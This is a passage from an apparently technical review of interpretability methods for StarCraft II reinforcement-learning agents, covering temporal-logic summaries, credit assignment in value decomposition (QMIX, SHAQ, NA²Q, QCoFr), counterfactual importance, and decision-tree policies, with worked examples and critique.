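
Suppose a formula is true in 90% of the agent's battles and 20% of the random agent's. Then

D = 0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.8) = 1.35 − 0.21 ≈ 1.15

The score is measured in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. If the formula is also true in 80% of the random agent's battles, the score falls to about 0.04, because the formula does little to distinguish this agent from the random one.

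Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, derived this score for a teacher who demonstrates an unknown task. They assume the teacher does at least as well as someone acting at random. Without that assumption, a formula and its opposite would get the same score, since 0.1 against 0.8 also gives 1.15. They also assume the teacher is trying to satisfy the formula. A StarCraft II agent is instead trained to collect reward, so a high score shows that a behaviour is unusual but not that the agent intended it.

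The score has a problem with formulas that are never true in the random battles. To avoid dividing by zero, the method replaces a rate of zero with a very small number, which must have been 10⁻¹⁰ because the highest score in the results, 23.03, equals ln(10¹⁰). But something that never happens in 1,000 battles could still have a true rate as high as about 0.3%. The choice of replacement number affects the ranking. One formula that was true in half of a group's battles and none of the random ones scored 10.82, while another that was true in 99% and 3% scored about 3.4. With a minimum rate of one in 1,000, the first would score 2.8 and rank below the second.

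The comparison also doesn't separate the agent's behavior from the circumstances of its battles. Each group contains particular kinds of battle, but the random agent's rate is calculated from all kinds. An undefended Command Center occurred in every battle of one expert group and in only 52% of the random agent's battles, mostly because of how the battles started. All three agents apparently faced the same 1,000 starting positions, so Sequeira and colleagues could have compared each group with the random agent's battles from the same starts.

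### Which of the expert's rules came back

The expert destroyed the Command Center in 52% of its battles, compared with 13% for the trained agent and 4% for the random one. After watching replays and looking at maps of the units' movements, Sequeira and colleagues described its four groups as follows:

- **245 battles:** something blocks the path to the Command Center and there is no Starport. The expert often captures a guarded building but usually loses all its units.
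- **224 battles:** the expert stays where it started, or captures one building and then waits.
- **224 battles:** the path is clear and the expert advances on the Command Center.
- **207 battles:** the expert captures the Starport, and the Banshees destroy the Command Center while the ground units stand still.

These groups are sensible, and the last is impressive because it involves a sequence of decisions. But the descriptions come from people watching replays, so the formulas need a separate check. The expert has six rules and follows the first that applies. The table compares each rule with the closest formula printed in the paper. It also gives the percentage of battles in which the formula was true, for the expert's group and for the random agent.

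| The expert's rule | Closest formula | Expert | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the centre lane is open and the Command Center is undefended, attack it | The Command Center is undefended, then ground units target it for 60 steps | 78% | 1% |
| 2. If there are Banshees, attack the Command Center with them alone | Banshees are present, then they target the Command Center for 60 steps | 100% | 0% |
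| 3. If there is a Starport and its guards are weaker, attack it | None | – | – |
| 4. If a path is clear and the Command Center's defenders are weaker, attack it | The agent has an advantage, then ground units target the Command Center for 50 steps | 2% | 0% |
| 5. If another guarded building has weaker guards, attack it | None | – | – |
| 6. Otherwise do nothing | The Command Center is defended, then ground units do nothing for 200 steps | 34% | 0% |

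Sequeira and colleagues call this "a good match", which seems too generous. The method recovered most of rules 1 and 2. It also recovered the waiting in rule 6, but not the reason for waiting, that no earlier rule applies. The evidence for rule 4 comes from about five of 245 battles. Rules 3 and 5 are missing from the paper, which prints only the three best sets of tactics for each group, but they might be in the full results in the supplementary material.

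The choice of features partly explains the gaps. There is a statement for targeting the Command Center but none for targeting the Starport, so the closest available description is advancing towards it. Rules 3 to 5 depend on whether the expert is stronger than the guards of a particular target. The expert judges this with a formula that accounts for how well each unit type fights the others. The extractor's "advantage" compares only the cost of the two whole forces, including the Command Center itself, so no temporal logic formula built from these features could reproduce the expert's test exactly.

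The word "alone" in rule 2 also lacks support. One formula for the Banshee group combines idle ground units with the arrival of aircraft, and Sequeira and colleagues interpret it as ground units staying out of the fight while the Banshees attack. But it is an action-goal formula whose goal is to have Banshees, so it describes the time before they arrive. It could be true because the infantry paused for one step after killing the last guard. The evidence that the ground units stand still during the attack comes from the replays rather than this formula.

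The same group provides the clearest evidence that a high score doesn't identify the agent's reason. "Banshees are present, then they target the Command Center" and "The agent is close to the Command Center, then the Banshees target it" both have the top score of 23.03. The first matches the expert's rule, while no rule uses distance. If the agent had been a neural network, nobody would have known which of the two to believe.

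A hand-written expert is therefore a valuable test, but the researchers made this one easier by basing the groups of units in the features partly on the expert's rules. They also set aside 10% of the battles for evaluation but report no results for them, so it is unclear how well the formulas fit new battles.

### The trained agent and a probable mix-up

In most of the 535 battles in the trained agent's largest group, the agent's units try to capture a guarded building and then wander around the centre, apparently avoiding the enemy. The formulas describe advancing on a building and, once certain guards are gone, targeting the Command Center. The targeting part requires only a single step of targeting, which also occurred in 24% of the random battles.

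No formula described the agent's wandering. This doesn't show that the agent was indecisive, because these templates can't express every purposeful tactic, such as "stay out of range until time runs out." Sequeira and colleagues do take it as a sign of indecision, reasoning that the method would otherwise have found a purposeful tactic.

In the second group, of 158 battles, the agent captures the Starport and attacks with Banshees, much as the expert does. It destroys the Command Center in 70% of these battles. The formulas show a difference that a casual viewer could easily miss. The trained agent usually orders the Banshees to move and fight whatever they meet, while the expert has them target the Command Center.

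However, one of this group's best-scoring formulas describes something impossible when read as an English sentence. Its condition is that the Starport still has guards, and its action is that the Banshees move and attack for 100 steps, but the agent cannot have Banshees until the guards are dead. The formula can still be true if the Banshees appear one step after the last guard dies, or if orders to aircraft that don't exist yet also count.

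The other two groups contain 205 battles, in which the agent loses all its units while attacking a guarded building, and just two battles. The paper appears to have swapped their formulas:

- For the group of 205, every printed rate for the trained agent is 50% or 100%, as one would expect from two battles.
- For the group of two, the rates include 85%, 96% and 99%, which two battles cannot produce.
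- The formulas for the group of 205 imply that both guarded buildings were gone at some point in every battle, but the agent destroyed both in only 5% of all its battles, or about 50 out of 1,000.

Sequeira and colleagues conclude from these formulas that the agent had a tactic of first destroying a guarded building and then going after the siege tanks that defend the Command Center. If the groups are swapped, the evidence for this tactic comes from one battle, in which ground units need only have targeted the tanks for a single step. The formulas that probably belong to the 205 battles are less interesting. One is that the agent loses all its units, which also happens in 63% of the random battles.

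### What a formula can leave open

More flexible templates would help with the missing rules. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes a search through the full language of a probabilistic temporal logic for formulas that distinguish desirable from undesirable strategies. But a larger language also contains more formulas that fit the recordings by coincidence, and people still have to choose the basic statements used to build the formulas.

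A formula can also be true only because the condition it depends on never occurs. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, examines formulas that researchers give agents as training goals. In one example, an agent has to cross a frozen lake, and if it ever visits a square called "act", it must later visit one called "reset". One successful path visits both squares. Another avoids "act", so it meets the requirement without having to visit "reset". To tell the two apart, Bacchiani checks whether the path would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible.

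SRI's condition-action template avoids this problem because the condition must occur at least once. Comparing the results with random play also removes many that the environment would produce anyway. But neither safeguard establishes that the agent acted because of the condition, as the tie between "Banshees are present" and "close to the Command Center" shows.

Like the Melbourne group's decision tree, the formulas describe an agent's regular behaviour, not the computation behind it. They can be enough to predict the agent in familiar battles, but finding out what it would do with Banshees far from the Command Center requires testing it in that situation.

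### Later tests against known policies

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a more demanding version of the known-policy test. Their agents follow hand-written policies to clear rubble and rescue victims in a simulated building. A "Rescue" agent removes rubble as soon as it finds it, and a "Search" agent explores every room first. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each agent's behaviour and had a language model turn the tree's conditions for the current decision into an explanation.

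The evaluation included ambiguous situations, in which both policies choose the same action now but will differ at the next step. A merely plausible explanation can't reliably pass this test. For the Search agent, explanations based on the tree identified the right strategy in 90% of 20 cases. Explanations based on examples of the agent's behaviour, or on no behavioural information, were never right, because the language model treated immediate rescue as the agent's goal. Even the tree-based explanations identified the Search agent's specific goal in only 35% of these cases.

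Some people in their user study made a similar mistake. They recognised that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of a different agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations aren't guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process.

The SRI test would have been stronger with such a pair of experts. One expert could attack the Command Center whenever it has Banshees, and the other only when the Banshees are close. Their recordings might look nearly the same in ordinary battles, so the test would show whether the method could tell them apart.

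Other researchers measure how well a set of rules matches an agent as a whole. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, learn logical rules from an agent's behaviour and compute an "activation rate", which measures how closely the rules for each action match what the agent does. They criticise summaries based on clustering for often lacking such a formal check. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) converts written explanations into rules that can be used to play in the agent's place.

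An agent that played by the recovered rules would quickly expose the gaps in SRI's results. Suppose someone rewrote the expert's printed formulas as instructions, so that "Banshees are present, then they target the Command Center" became an order to attack whenever there are Banshees. The agent would have no instruction to capture the Starport, so it would never get any Banshees.

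## Dividing credit for a battle among the units

In SMAC, the units on a team share one reward. When three Stalkers (walking machines that shoot from a distance) beat five Zealots (warriors who have to get close to strike), that reward doesn't show whether one Stalker won the fight, two won it together, or the team needed all three. Much of the work on explaining SMAC teams therefore focuses on which unit or group of units was responsible for the result, rather than on why a unit took a particular action.

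The usual method is value decomposition, which writes the team's Q-value as a function of a separate Q-value for each unit. Researchers developed it to make training feasible. In a battle of eight Marines against eight, each Marine compares only its own 13 orders, so the team needs 104 Q-values instead of one for each of its millions of joint actions.

### From a sum to a mixing network

This shortcut works only if the units' separate best orders also form the team's best joint action. Researchers call this requirement the individual-global-max principle. The simplest way to satisfy it is to add up the Q-values, as an algorithm called VDN (value decomposition networks) does:

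Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

A sum cannot represent teamwork, such as a unit whose shots matter only if a teammate fires at the same target. QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network f, called the mixing network, which also receives the full state s of the battle:

Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), where f rises whenever any Qᵢ rises

Because f is monotonic in this sense, each unit can still choose its order on its own. But f passes all the Q-values through shared hidden layers, with weights that depend on the state, so no single weight belongs to one unit. Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023) point out in *NA²Q* that QMIX does not explicitly show how it assigns credit.

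The Q-values that go into the network are no easier to interpret. If one unit's Q-values all doubled and the network halved them, the team's value and every order would stay the same. A unit with a Q-value of 6 may therefore not have contributed more than one with a Q-value of 3. Even VDN's sum has this problem, since adding 5 to all of one unit's Q-values and subtracting 5 from all of another's changes neither the total nor any order. Training compares only the total with the rewards, so the rewards don't determine how that total is divided among the units.

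The mixing network also has no role after training, when each unit chooses the order with its own highest Q-value. A credit score from this network describes how the training algorithm divided its estimate among the units. That division may have shaped what the units learned, but no unit uses it to choose an order.

### Three ways to credit a team of three

Even with a perfectly readable formula, "who contributed most?" can have several answers. In this invented example, units A and C attack an enemy together while B draws off the others. The team's value is the sum of these terms:

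| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| A alone | 1 |
| B alone | 3 |
| C alone | 1 |
| A and C as a pair | 4 |
| The other two pairs | 0 |

The total is 9. Suppose that a term disappears if a unit in it leaves the team. There are at least three reasonable ways to give credit:

- **By individual term:** B comes first with 3, and A and C have 1 each.
- **By loss:** without A the team loses 5, without C it loses 5, and without B it loses only 3, so B comes last. These losses add up to 13 because they count the pair term twice.
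- **By Shapley value:** imagine the units joining the team one at a time, and average what each adds over all possible orders of joining. A adds 1 if it joins before C and 5 if it joins after, so it averages 3. C also averages 3, and B always adds 3. The credits add up to 9.

Depending on the definition, B is therefore the most important unit, the least important, or equal to the others. Researchers have to decide what a credit score should measure before they can check whether it is right.

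### Shapley credit in SHAQ

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, build the Shapley value into Q-learning. For a group C of teammates, they define what unit i adds by taking action aᵢ in state s:

Φᵢ(s, aᵢ | C) = max Q(C with i) − max Q(C)

Each maximum is over the actions of the units in C. The unit's credit is a weighted average over all the groups it could join:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ over C of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × Φᵢ(s, aᵢ | C)

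The weight is the share of joining orders in which exactly the units in C come before i. In the example, the weight is 1/3 when A joins first, 1/6 when it joins after only unit B, 1/6 when it joins after only unit C, and 1/3 when it joins last. A's credit is 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5 + 1/3 × 5 = 3.

SHAQ doesn't measure what smaller groups can achieve, though. It learns from the full team's reward and fits the sum

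δ₁Q₁ + δ₂Q₂ + … + δₙQₙ

where δᵢ is 1 if unit i takes its own best order and a learned number of at least 1 otherwise. (With every δᵢ fixed at 1, SHAQ becomes VDN.) A small network estimates δᵢ from the unit's Q-value and the average Q-value of randomly sampled teammates. The groups therefore enter the calculation only through learned averages, and no battle with a missing unit ever tests them.

Oddly, the theory also gives each unit an equal share of the team's value when every unit takes its best order, whatever its role. If B's own term were 6 instead of 3, the ordinary Shapley values would be 3, 6 and 3, but SHAQ's theory would give each unit 4. The credits can therefore differ between units only when at least one unit doesn't take its best order.

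Equal shares also conflict with another of Wang and colleagues' aims, which is to give a useless unit zero. They try to allow for this by writing each unit's value as a positive share of the team's value, minus an offset. But their printed conditions require that no offset be negative and that a positively weighted sum of the offsets be zero, so every offset must be zero. A useless unit could then get zero only if the whole team's value were zero.

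Wang and colleagues illustrate the credits on 3m, a small map with three Marines on each side. To produce mistakes, they made the units choose random orders 80% of the time. In one frame, a Marine faces away from the enemy and is out of range, and its credit is 0.84, which they describe as around zero. The other two Marines are attacking and have higher credits. The one that has lost more health has the highest credit, which they attribute to a greater contribution. However, a Marine may lose more health because it protected its teammates or because it stood in the wrong place.

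When the Marines follow their learned policy without random orders, their credits are almost identical, which Wang and colleagues count as confirmation of the theory. VDN and QMIX also give nearly identical values there, though Wang and colleagues report that the other methods no longer do so on harder maps. Liu and colleagues, looking at a different map, say that QMIX's values are hard to understand because they are roughly equal. The same pattern can't support one method and count against another without independent evidence of what the credits should be.

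### Individual and pair terms in NA²Q

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, neural attention additive Q-learning or NA²Q, makes the individual and pair terms explicit:

Q_team = f₀(s) + Σ αᵢ fᵢ(Qᵢ) + Σ αᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(Qᵢ, Qⱼ)

The first sum has one term for each unit, and the second has one for each pair. Each f is a small neural network. Since fᵢ takes one input and fᵢⱼ takes two, researchers can plot them as a curve and a heat map, respectively. The weights α are positive and add up to 1. Another part of the network computes them from the full state and a compressed summary of what each unit has observed. The contribution of a unit or pair is its f multiplied by its α.

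Three units need six such terms, but 27 units need 378. Including groups of every size would bring the total for 27 units to about 134 million. Liu and colleagues found that adding groups of three improved play in their tests, but they stopped at pairs because larger groups are hard to visualise.

A pair term may measure more than teamwork. Because fᵢⱼ receives both Q-values, it can include part of what one unit contributes alone. In the example, a network that gave A an individual term of 3 and the pair a term of 2 would reach the same total of 9. The training error depends on the total, so it wouldn't show which division was better.

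On the map 3s_vs_5z, where three Stalkers fight five Zealots, Liu and colleagues examined a moment when Stalker 2 was kiting, or leading enemies around while staying out of their reach. Stalker 2 had an individual contribution of 1.089, higher than that of either teammate. The other two Stalkers were attacking together and had by far the highest pair contribution. These results agree with what an experienced player would say about the scene.

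They also collected 32 battles from each of ten separately trained teams, and most of Stalker 2's contributions in these battles were negative. Liu and colleagues suggest that kiting gets Stalker 2 killed earlier, so more of the data come from after its death. That could be true, since a useful manoeuvre may still end badly. But if kiting can explain both a high score and a low one, neither score tests the explanation well. It would be better to leave out the steps after Stalker 2's death. If the explanation is right, the remaining contributions should be mostly positive.

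The curves for each unit were similar across the ten teams, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the scores are not an accident of one training run. The method could still divide the credit wrongly in the same way every time.

### Larger groups in QCoFr

In October 2025 a group that included two of the NA²Q researchers published a method for larger groups. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, call it continued fraction Q-learning, or QCoFr. It computes the team's value as a weighted sum of "ladders", each of which is a fraction inside a fraction:

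F = 1 ÷ (w₁·Q + 1 ÷ (w₂·Q + … + 1 ÷ (w_d·Q)))

Each w·Q is a weighted sum of all the units' Q-values, and d is the number of levels. Calling the two sums in a two-level ladder x and y gives

F = 1 ÷ (x + 1/y) = y ÷ (1 + xy)

The product xy multiplies the Q-values of different units, so the formula can represent interactions without a separate term for every group. The number of weights grows only linearly with the number of units. To assign credit, Xu and colleagues expand the fraction into a sum of products of Q-values and use each product's coefficient as the score for the group of units in it.

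The printed formula raises two problems for anyone who wants to read these scores. For small values, the two-level ladder expands to

y − xy² + x²y³ − …

The formula's expansion around zero has no simple product of two units' values, such as Q₁Q₂. Pairs appear only in more complicated terms such as Q₁Q₂², so it is unclear which coefficient a pair's score refers to, unless the program adds constants that the formula leaves out or expands around a point other than zero.

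The second problem is that a higher value for a unit can lower the team's value. With one unit and both weights equal to 1, F is 0.5 when Q is 1 but only 0.3 when Q is 3. Xu and colleagues try to satisfy the individual-global-max principle by keeping each level's output non-negative, but the team's value can still fall as a unit's value rises. A positive score in such a network therefore wouldn't guarantee that the unit was helping.

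Xu and colleagues compared QCoFr with nine other methods, including VDN, QMIX, SHAQ and NA²Q, using five training runs for each. They plot the win rates as curves instead of listing percentages. They report that QCoFr did best on all three scenarios they used from the randomised SMACv2 and on almost all of six SMAC maps, with the clearest advantage on the two hardest maps.

Modelling interactions accounts for only part of this advantage. QCoFr also includes a module that compresses each unit's memory into the information most useful for predicting its best action, and uses the result to set the weights of the ladders. Xu and colleagues credit this module for the fact that a version with one-level ladders, which models no interactions, still beat QMIX. NA²Q improved when they added the same module to it but remained behind QCoFr on three very hard maps, so the ladders seem to help as well.

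Deeper ladders helped only up to a point. On 3s_vs_5z, two levels did better than one, while on 6h_vs_8z, with six units against eight, the best depth was six. Greater depth also makes the result harder to read because there are more groups to consider. Five Marines can form 15 groups of one or two, but 30 groups of up to four. Xu and colleagues show only the five groups with the highest weights in their example of a four-level network on 5m_vs_6m.

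The same group later assigned weights to learned concepts instead of units. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) computes one set of weights for single concepts and another for interactions between concepts.

### The replay of 3s_vs_5z

Xu and colleagues support their claim of interpretability mainly with replays. Their most detailed example is a battle on 3s_vs_5z, which they divide into three phases:

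1. Stalker 2 draws off four Zealots while Stalkers 1 and 3 kill the fifth. Stalker 2 has the highest individual contribution, 1.337, and Stalkers 1 and 3 have the highest pair contribution.
2. Stalker 3 draws away two of the remaining Zealots while Stalkers 1 and 2 attack the others. The pair contribution of Stalkers 1 and 2 rises, and so does Stalker 3's individual contribution.
3. All three regroup and concentrate their fire on the last enemies. The credit becomes more evenly spread.

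They conclude that the match between behaviour and scores "confirms the interpretability of QCoFr". The second phase is the most persuasive evidence. If Stalker 2 had a high score in every situation, Stalker 3's score wouldn't have risen above it when the two changed roles.

But many other quantities also change when the roles change. A count of the Zealots chasing each Stalker would show much the same pattern, and a score based on health or distance from the enemy might too. None of these necessarily measures how much a unit contributed to winning.

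NA²Q had already produced the same interpretation of this map, but this adds only a little support because the two methods come from overlapping research groups and use almost the same formula to set their weights. The map also starts every battle from the same positions, which could easily make Stalker 2 the kiter each time.

The interpretations are also flexible, because a unit's retreat can be used to explain either a low score or a high one. On 5m_vs_6m, Marine 1 leaves the fight with low health and scores only 0.552. Xu and colleagues explain that it is avoiding an early death and so isn't contributing to the team. On 3s_vs_5z, a Stalker that moves away from its teammates gets the highest individual score, which they explain as kiting. The two cases do differ, since the Stalker draws four enemies away with it, but the researchers know this from the replay, not from the score. If Marine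 1 had scored highly, they could have said that it was preserving itself for later.

Xu and colleagues chose the episodes and knew the scores when they described them. A fairer test would pick moments at random, show experienced players the replay without the scores, and ask them to rank the units and pairs. Close agreement would show that the scores match expert opinion, but the experts would also be interpreting the replay and could be wrong about which units won the battle.

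The scores can't be checked against a correct answer because none is known. The high win rate shows that the team's total value was a good guide for training, but the division of that total among the units could still be arbitrary.

### Replacing a unit's orders with random ones

A unit's importance can be assessed without an observer's judgement by changing what the unit does and measuring the effect on the reward. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, define a unit as important if the team's reward changes a lot when the unit's actions become random. This is close to credit by loss in the example of A, B and C, except that the unit stays in the battle.

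Trying every combination of units at every step would take too long, so their method, EMAI, learns which units it can safely disrupt. It gives each unit a "masking agent" that decides at each step whether to let the unit's order through or replace it with a random one. Training the masking agents has two aims:

- keep the team's expected reward as close as possible to its original level, which the researchers estimate from 500 undisturbed games;
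- mask as many units as possible, with a small bonus for each one.

If the masking agents can randomise the orders of five of eight Marines without affecting the reward, the other three are important. A unit is more important at a given step if its masking agent is less likely to mask it. The method needs to query the units' orders and observe the reward, but it doesn't need access to their networks. EMAI trains the masking agents with a QMIX-style mixing network, but its importance scores come from the agents' decisions, not that network's weights.

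Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on three SMAC maps and four tasks outside StarCraft II. At each step they randomised the order of the unit that a method ranked as most important, and compared the result with randomising a unit chosen at random:

score = |reward with top-ranked unit disrupted − original reward| ÷ |reward with random unit disrupted − original reward|

If the original reward is 20 and falls to 18 when random units are disrupted but to 15 when the top-ranked units are disrupted, the score is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. A score of 1 means the ranking is no better than chance.

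Chen and colleagues compared EMAI with three other methods, one of which ranks units by their learned values, such as the Q-values in QMIX. EMAI scored highest on all seven tasks, by 11% to 118%. On 27m_vs_30m, the SMAC map with the most units, the other methods scored close to 1 or below it. So on that map a unit's learned value was a poor guide to how much its actions mattered, which is direct evidence against reading ordinary Q-values as credit. Chen and colleagues did not test the individual and pair terms of NA²Q or QCoFr, so the result doesn't show whether those terms can be read as credit.

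The test also favours EMAI, which learned from random orders and then faced a test with random orders. Two further experiments changed the battle in other ways. In the first, Chen and colleagues added noise to the top-ranked unit's observations. In the second, they tried to improve its play by replacing its order with one recorded in a similar situation from a high-reward battle. These are the average changes in the team's reward over 500 battles:

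| Map | Noise, ranked by learned value | Noise, ranked by EMAI | Better orders, ranked by learned value | Better orders, ranked by EMAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | −0.53 | −1.43 | +0.26 | +0.92 |
| 1c3s5z | −0.21 | −0.68 | +0.37 | +0.75 |
| 27m_vs_30m | −0.35 | −1.41 | +0.84 | +1.11 |

EMAI found units whose disruption hurt the team more and whose correction helped it more. These results are more convincing than the first test because EMAI didn't train on either kind of change. However, the comparison lacks a row for randomly chosen units, which would have shown whether ranking by learned value helped at all.

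Chen and colleagues also interpret replays of 27m_vs_30m, in which EMAI marks the Marines on the flanks as important. They explain that these units spread out to form a partial encirclement. In a survey of 36 people, 75% said that EMAI's choices fitted human intuition better, and 58% found them helpful for identifying flaws in the strategy. Like the replays of 3s_vs_5z, these judgements show that the explanations are plausible, but the measured changes in reward are stronger evidence for them.

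Randomising one unit at a time can miss important units that have a substitute. If either of two Marines could kill the last enemy, disrupting one doesn't change the outcome, but disrupting both would lose the battle. The masking agents can partly account for this because they train together, but they still score units individually, not in pairs.

Researchers can also measure pair effects by disrupting two units at once. In the example of A, B and C, the team loses 5 without A, 5 without C and 6 without either. Adding the two separate losses and subtracting the joint one gives 5 + 5 − 6 = 4, which is the pair term. On 3s_vs_5z this would take seven sets of battles: one undisturbed, three with a single Stalker randomised and three with a pair randomised. If QCoFr's scores for the first phase are right in this sense, Stalkers 1 and 3 should show the largest pair effect, and Stalker 2 should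 have the largest individual effect after subtracting the pair effects.

Even then, the score would measure what Stalker 2's movements achieved, not why it made them. A Stalker that reacts to the Zealots could get the same score as one that follows a fixed schedule, because random orders would disrupt both in the same way.

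## Trees, action patterns and concepts for teams of units

Some researchers have made a unit's choice of orders readable by building SMAC policies from decision trees, learned concepts or program code. Others have kept an ordinary team of neural networks and summarised recordings of its battles as short patterns of action. The main difference is whether the readable representation selects the order or describes it afterwards, as the Melbourne group's surrogate tree does.

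### Decision trees that play the battle

*MIXRTs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), short for "mixing recurrent soft decision trees", trained decision trees to play SMAC directly rather than to imitate a separate network. Three of the researchers later developed NA²Q.

An ordinary tree asks yes/no questions, such as whether the army has more than 18 units. A soft tree takes both branches at every split, with a probability for each. The probability of the left branch is

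p = σ(w · o + v · h + b)

where o is the list of numbers the unit observes, h is what it remembers from the previous step, and w, v and b are learned. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because p changes smoothly with the weights, Q-learning can adjust a soft tree gradually, as it would a network.

Each leaf holds one learned number. The tree's output is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. The unit multiplies the output by a separate learned weight for each order to get its Q-values. It also keeps the output as part of h for the next step, which is how earlier steps affect later Q-values.

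In an invented example, a tree has a single split, and the sum inside σ is 1.3. The left branch has a probability of 0.79 and the right branch 0.21. If the left leaf holds 1 and the right leaf −0.5, the output is 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.68. With weights of 3 for attacking and −1 for moving west, the Q-values are about 2.0 and −0.7, so the unit attacks.

Under these equations, one tree's Q-values are all the same output multiplied by fixed weights, so the unit could only choose between two orders. It would choose the order with the largest weight when the output is positive and the one with the smallest when it is negative. Liu and colleagues therefore add up 32 trees, each three levels deep, for a total of 224 splits. Each split weighs every observed feature as well as the 32 remembered numbers, which have no labels.

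In their example, from the map 3m, the largest weights at one split belong to the unit's own health, whether it can see enemy 2, and its relation to that enemy. High values favour the left leaf, which supports attacking enemy 2, and low values favour moving west. Liu and colleagues consider this intuitive, since attacking is more worthwhile when the unit is likely to survive. This is a fair description of the split, but the unit's action depends on the sum over all 32 trees, and the other 31 could outweigh this one.

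### Masking the features that matter most

Liu and colleagues summarise all the splits by calculating an importance score for each feature. They multiply the feature's weight at each split just above the leaves by the probability of reaching that split, then add up the results. On 2s3z, where each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots, a unit's own health was more important for Zealots than for Stalkers. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because Zealots fight at the front.

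The score ignores whether the two leaves below a split differ. A feature with a large weight could therefore rank highly without affecting any order. Fortunately, Liu and colleagues also tested the ranking on the trained policy. At every step they replaced some of the features with zeros, starting from either the least or the most important, and measured how often the team still won:

| Features masked | 3m, least / most important | 2s3z, least / most important | 5m_vs_6m, least / most important |
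|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 5% | 100% / 83% | 100% / 94% | 49% / 13% |
| 10% | 97% / 64% | 100% / 41% | 42% / 0% |
| 20% | 82% / 13% | 71% / 3% | 16% / 0% |
| 30% | 48% / 0% | 47% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The ranking contains information about what the policy uses. Masking features is better evidence of this than a replay, because it shows the effect of changing the policy's input. But the low-ranked features matter too, especially on 5m_vs_6m, where masking the bottom 5% lowered the win rate by 14 percentage points. An explanation that lists only the top features would therefore omit information the team needs to win.

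Masking an enemy's features with zeros can also make a living enemy disappear, because SMAC sets all of an enemy's features to zero when that enemy is dead or out of sight. The drop in wins may therefore come partly from units no longer responding to an attacker. Counting the orders that change when a feature is masked would show more directly whether the feature influenced the decision it supposedly explains.

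### The price of using trees

The trees cost little in playing strength. These are the average win rates over eight training runs, with different ways of choosing orders and mixing the units' Q-values:

| Map | Networks with VDN's sum | Networks with a tree mixer | Trees with a tree mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| 3s5z | 82% | 88% | 84% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 76% | 79% | 85% |

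The last two columns differ only in whether networks or trees choose the orders. The gaps between their results are small compared with the standard deviations between runs, which were 5 to 15 points. In further comparisons, MIXRTs came close to the best of four network-based methods on most hard maps and beat all four on 6h_vs_8z.

Liu and colleagues found that simpler soft trees, without memory or an ensemble, played clearly worse, but these additions also made the trees harder to follow. On 3m the system has 20,880 learned parameters, fewer than half as many as QMIX but still far too many for a person to trace a decision by hand.

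### A battle reduced to eight lines

Wai, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, left the policy alone and summarised what it did. They trained a team with QMIX on a map called 4t, where two identical groups of four units face each other, and recorded 1,100 battles. Their method then works in stages:

1. A memory network called EM-ART stores the units' actions with the time of each. It merges a new event with a stored one if they are similar enough and otherwise stores it separately. A setting called vigilance determines how similar they must be.
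2. To retrieve a battle, the program divides it into intervals and averages the events in each, so that the dominant action stands out.
3. One algorithm keeps the significant actions across the team, and another removes repetitions over time.
4. The program writes the result in symbols, such as W for moving west and A₃ for attacking enemy 3.

The table shows a winning battle before and after the units' actions are merged:

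| Steps | Orders of the four units | Merged pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | W, W, W, W | W |
| 4–6 | S, N, N, S | S and N |
| 7–9 | W, W, W, W | W |
| 10–12 | E, E, E, E | E |
| 13–15 | A₀, A₀, A₀, A₀ | A₀ |
| 16–18 | A₃, A₃, A₃, A₃ | A₃ |
| 19–21 | A₁, A₃, A₁, A₁ | A₁ |
| 22–24 | A₁, A₁, A₂, A₁ | A₁ |
| 25–27 | A₂, A₂, A₂, A₂ | A₂ |
| 28–30 | A₂, A₂, A₂, E | A₂ |

Combining repeated lines leaves eight. Wai and colleagues conclude that the team positions itself before firing and then concentrates on one enemy at a time, always in the order 0, 3, 1, 2. The pattern shows focus fire as spectators use the term, and it is much easier to follow than 30 steps of four orders each.

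Merging may have removed the most interesting detail, though, because the final pattern shows only that the team attacked enemy 1. In steps 19 to 21, three units switch to enemy 1 while one keeps firing at enemy 3. If enemy 3 was nearly dead, the team may have left only one unit on it to avoid overkill.

The pattern also contains no conditions, so it doesn't show whether the team attacked enemy 0 first because that enemy was closest, weakest or first to come into range. It lists only what the units did and when, and a policy based on timing alone can win on some fixed SMAC maps without observing the enemy. The QMIX team may well have reacted to the battle, but this summary would look the same if it hadn't. Wai and colleagues propose adding state information in future work.

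They also suggest that another team could adopt these patterns and perform about as well. A win on 4t by a team following the timetable would show that the timetable is sufficient there, but not that the original team used one. Changing where the enemies start would be more informative. A team that still attacked them in the order 0, 3, 1, 2 would probably be following the enemies' numbers, while one that changed the order would be responding to something else.

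### Learned concepts in Escaping Local Views

Sun and colleagues' method, Escaping Local Views (ELV), puts a layer of "concepts" between a unit's memory and its Q-values. ELV learns these concepts during training, and the researchers label them afterwards.

Each unit combines its current observation, its previous action and its memory into 64 numbers. From these it computes 16 concepts. Every concept has one list of 16 numbers for "present" and another for "absent", and a probability p that blends them:

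c = p × c(present) + (1 − p) × c(absent)

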